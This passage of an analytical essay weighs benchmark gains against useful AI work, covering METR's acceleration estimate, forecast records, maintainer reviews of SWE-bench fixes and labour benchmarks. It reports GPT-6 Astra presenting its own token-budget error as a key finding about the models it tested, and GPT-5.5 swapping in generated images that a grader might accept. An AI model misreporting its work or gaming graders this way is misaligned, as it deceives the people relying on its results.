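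METR never claimed that a model with a 50% horizon of *X* hours can take over all tasks shorter than *X* hours. In its January note, METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and measuring reliability even at 99% would take about 300 very different tasks of each length.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A trend may also speed up if AI helps to build its successors. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether this was happening, using internal data and about 15 interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this more broadly, as Anthropic developing its systems around twice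 as quickly as a year earlier.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

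METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast; if the total is 1.3 times, AI alone would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The withheld material may strengthen the case, as Mowshowitz thinks METR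 is implying, but outsiders can't judge how much.

The comparison also assumes that a one-point gain on AECI represents the same improvement at 160 as at 130, which no one can guarantee for any capability index. It also assumes that Anthropic did not start targeting the index's benchmarks more closely in training after October 2025.

Even if the scores are right, they may show a single jump rather than a faster pace. A company that trains a much larger model can gain a lot at once, then return to its old speed. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data well. These fits use few data points, so a few more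 models could change which one fits best.

The episode also led to an argument over a very small difference. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

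The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the hidden evidence.

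### Forecasts that people can score

Another way to judge a trend is to compare what informed people expected with what happened. Someone who gives small gains too much weight should, over time, predict more progress than occurs. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering the past 18 months and found mostly the opposite error. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected far too little progress, and so did the public. AI researchers came closer but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

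One of the largest forecasting errors was on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In August 2025 Todd predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The top score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model scored 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April.

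Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underrated low scores. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step in ability as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. FrontierMath's top score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025 and then to 94% in the next nine months. Those two rises are about equal on such a curve, so the 2026 gain was close to a continuation of the previous year's progress, even though it looked like a sudden leap.

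Two extra points on a benchmark where every model scores near zero may be early evidence of a large change, if they are not luck. The usual advice to ignore small gains may therefore not apply there. On a test with 300 problems, a rise from 2% to 4% is six more problems solved, so ruling out luck would still take repeated runs or results from several models.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but the median was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on the hacking benchmark Cybench. A small error in the assumed pace of progress grows with time, and Todd's worst misses were forecasts for more than a year ahead.

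Todd's record is a small sample of five formal forecasts. In three, the result fell within the stated range, and the other two predicted progress that was much too slow. The five are not independent tests, because models that reason at length about problems with checkable answers do better on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon alike. A forecaster who misjudged such models could be wrong on all three measures.

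People who predict particular events have a more mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. A miss presumably often means that the predicted event did not happen within the year, so these forecasters sometimes expected too much.

Forecasters can overreact as well. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called its result "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their scenario *AI 2027* had predicted very fast progress, and actual progress had been 70% to 90% as fast. All of them now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would choose over the best human research team. The new forecasts may prove right, but they depend heavily on an estimate that could be 1.3 or 3 and on evidence that the forecasters have not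 seen.

### Progress on tests, or progress?

Comparing benchmark forecasts with actual results shows only that test scores rose faster than people expected. Developers train models on problems with known answers, and Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between solving those problems and having new ideas.

In mathematics, the gap between test scores and real ability turned out to be small. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The models could not have memorised these solutions, because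 nobody had solved the problems before. The rise in FrontierMath scores therefore reflected a real increase in mathematical ability, even if benchmark-specific training contributed to the last few points.

Revenue is further evidence from outside the tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Customers evidently valued the models much more than forecasters had expected, although revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as the models' ability.

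The evidence of progress is weaker outside software. METR's judgement tasks, which are closer than its software tasks to much of what professionals do, show slower progress. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

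## Studies of real work: whether higher scores mean more useful output

Economic statistics respond slowly to AI and reflect many other things, so some researchers have studied individual pieces of work instead. They ask whether a professional would accept a model's output, or whether people finish sooner when they use the model. Many of the models in these studies also have benchmark scores, so we can compare those scores with the studies' results.

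### Fixes that pass the checks and fail the review

SWE-bench Verified uses a program to grade fixes, whereas the maintainers of an open-source project read each proposed change and either merge it or ask for revisions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of its 500 tasks. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

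METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections must reflect taste. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the grading program, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the grading program.

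Many of the rejected fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program or did not solve the reported bug, even though they had passed the benchmark's checks. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had mostly found the opposite problem, checks that reject correct fixes.

The 24 points are based on first drafts, since the models had no chance to revise their changes after the review, as a human developer normally would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

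There is no sign that the gap narrowed with newer models. Scores from the grading program rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap may have widened or stayed the same. The newest of the five models came out in September 2025, so the study doesn't show what has happened since.

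Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic checks on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, a gain of more than nine percentage points. But the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's fixes, because most of the gain came from fixes that now worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed one more task than Opus 4 but wrote substantially worse code. The larger gain on the benchmark was therefore not the more useful one, although each of these differences is uncertain with only 95 tasks and four reviewers.

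### Two trials with experienced developers

Even code that maintainers accept can take longer to produce with AI than without it. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, had them list tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

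The result applies to the tools of early 2025, which are long out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the newcomers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were often missing. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

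Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take ten hours each by hand and nine with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer withholds the last two tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR thinks the error is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving. Other faults are harder to correct. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so their recorded times meant little, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks or paying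 more for short, intensive experiments.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other studies test AI without a human user and compare its finished work with a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval, launched in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. In one task, an account manager prepares a price quote for medical equipment. Experts judge whether the AI's result or the professional's is better. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. OpenAI describes the tasks as drawn directly from professionals' real work, though the professionals wrote them for the test.

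The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that clients on the freelance platform Upwork had paid for, at an average of about $630 each. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care firm. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

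| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Typical result | report, spreadsheet or slides | 3D model, video, design or audio |
| Best score at launch | just under half (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Later scores | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026), 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

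OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports the 84.9% figure, but the same model scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Depending on which figure they saw, a reader might have thought that AI was about to replace most office workers or that it was nearly useless.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, attribute most of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to the kind of work each tests. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, at which language models are strong. The Remote Labor Index selects projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, and models are much weaker with images, video and 3D shapes. In an early analysis of failed projects, 46% had amateurish results and 36% were incomplete. An otherwise good project can fail because a file is missing or a house's design changes between two drawings.

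Brand and Burnham also point to the projects' greater length, but this probably matters less. The Center for AI Safety later found that models were no less successful on index projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon therefore fits the index poorly, unlike METR's software tasks, where longer tasks are harder.

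Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes. But Claude Opus 4.5 had already had more time and software, and it scored only about 4%. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in nearly the same setup in which Fable 5 scored 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more. (Early reports such as Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5 16.1%, when only 218 of the 240 projects had results.)

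*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives a November figure of 99 projects completed out of 240, taken from Anthropic's own launch comparisons. When the benchmark launched, the best agent had completed six. Luck could not plausibly produce that rise, and only an extraordinary change in the setup could explain most of it.

Neither score measures the share of a job that AI can do. In both tests, the model gets clear instructions and all the files it needs, and is judged on a single submission, whereas a client or manager usually changes the request along the way. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham expect that models with near-perfect scores would change these professions as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

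### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI gave models less tidy instructions for 11 tasks that its own employees do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. The models had to find the relevant background themselves, and Epoch AI graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 65% of the required items on average.

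They count 65% of the tasks as failures, because they would have rejected the work or sent it back if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Unless someone caught the mistake, an employee who relied on its report would have been worse off than with no report.

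Neither of the two newer models that lead Epoch AI's capability index met the standard when Hong tested them in November (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Eleven tasks at one small research organisation are a narrow sample, and people who set the standard for their own jobs may set it high. But they had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

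### What people and companies report

Surveys cover far more people than these tests do, but rely on what people say about themselves. In a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 American and British scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% gain in productivity, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*. Such estimates can be wrong even about whether AI helps, as METR's first trial showed, and Anthropic's engineers were also judging their employer's product.

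In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies said AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before, although the models had improved greatly in the meantime.

The gap between scores and useful output exists partly because the models are not as good as their scores suggest, and partly because companies are slow to use them. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's test exclude the effect of slow adoption, because someone has already set the model up and given it the work. Their results show that in the autumn of 2026 even the best models could not reliably do whole tasks to a professional standard. But few companies can have reorganised their work around a two-month-old model, so a survey taken in August mostly reflects earlier models and old habits.

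There is also a limit that neither better models nor faster adoption will remove. If AI makes a share *f* of someone's work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the work as a whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25–35% of the work of making software. If *f* is 30%, an AI that doubles the speed of coding makes the whole job 18% faster, a tenfold increase makes it 37% faster, and even instant code would make it only 43% faster. That limit rises only when AI takes over more of the other stages. The survey of scientists is consistent with this. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk, presumably because AI helps them have ideas faster than they can test them.

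Freelance work might show the effects sooner, since clients can stop hiring from one week to the next. OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from such projects, and a shift in demand does not show which models caused it.

### Whether small gains predict useful work

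The ideal study would measure how much useful work people get from each of dozens of models and correlate that with the models' benchmark scores, but nobody seems to have published one. Only a handful of models have been tested on both.

Large gains in scores do go with more useful work. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of tasks passed in METR's sample rose from 30 to 63, and maintainers accepted far more of the fixes. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 30 points between METR's first trial and early 2026. Over roughly the same period, the estimate for the returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster. The selection problems make the size of that change doubtful, but they probably made the benefit look smaller than it was.

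With small gains the connection mostly disappears. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capability index in October, by about three points if we combine the 166 that Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give for Fable 5.1 with Hinchcliffe's figure of 169 for Astra. On Epoch AI's own work the two tied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the model 0.9 points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, yet Astra completed 50 of the Remote Labor Index's projects and Fable 5 only 38. (The setups may have differed, and a gap of 12 projects could be luck.)

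A much bigger lead on one benchmark can also disappear on another. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5 scored 44.5%. On the main set of FrontierCode, which tests whether a maintainer would merge the code, Astra scored 53.3% and Fable 5 scored 53.5%.

Results on one work-based test do not predict results on another very well either. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, 41.3% against 21.3%, a difference too large to be chance. But Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which runs OpenAI's public tasks with an AI judge, ranks Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Fable 5.2 sixth with 1830. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the top six are practically level. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' other test of office work, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than both models. A company that mostly needs spreadsheets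 and reports would gain little from the model that is best at animation and 3D design.

Small gains matter so little partly because they rarely let anyone stop checking the work, as with the law firm that has to check every line. If a model goes from meeting 65% of Epoch AI's requirements to meeting 66%, someone still has to fix its work. Epoch AI could hand basic charts over to Fable 5.1 only because it met the whole standard.

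Low scores on the Remote Labor Index would also have been easy to underrate, as Todd did with low scores on FrontierMath. The best result rose from six projects at launch to ten with Opus 4.6, an increase that could easily have been luck. By November 2026 it was 99 projects.

### Higher costs, later results and new targets

Researchers can finish a standard benchmark within hours of a model's release, but studies of work take months. When METR published its study of maintainers in March 2026, the newest model in it was half a year old. The Remote Labor Index is faster but expensive. With a limit of $50 a project, running the agents can cost up to $12,000 per model, and with Fable 5's higher limit it can cost up to $36,000. Three people then have to judge each of the 240 results.

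The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human graders with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge's scores agreed with theirs on older models. The judge scored newer models far too high, giving 17.9% to GPT-5.5 (people gave 6.3%) and 18.8% to Opus 4.8 (people gave 8.3%). It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge can therefore help show which of two very different models is better, but not how much of the work a client would accept.

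The judge's mistakes also suggest how developers could raise a score without improving the work. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made the pictures with an image generator instead. They looked good, and a grader who did not open the 3D file would have had no reason to reject them.

Developers now have a reason to care about these scores, since OpenAI has used GDPval in its launch tables and Anthropic has used the Remote Labor Index. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an instruction that ended "The goal is clean, mergeable code." OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test, and a similar instruction is built into its coding product, so customers benefit too. It is less certain that customers benefit from higher scores on GDPval, because 220 of the tasks are public and about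 5% require forecasts of a period that is now over. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can search the web can look up what happened.
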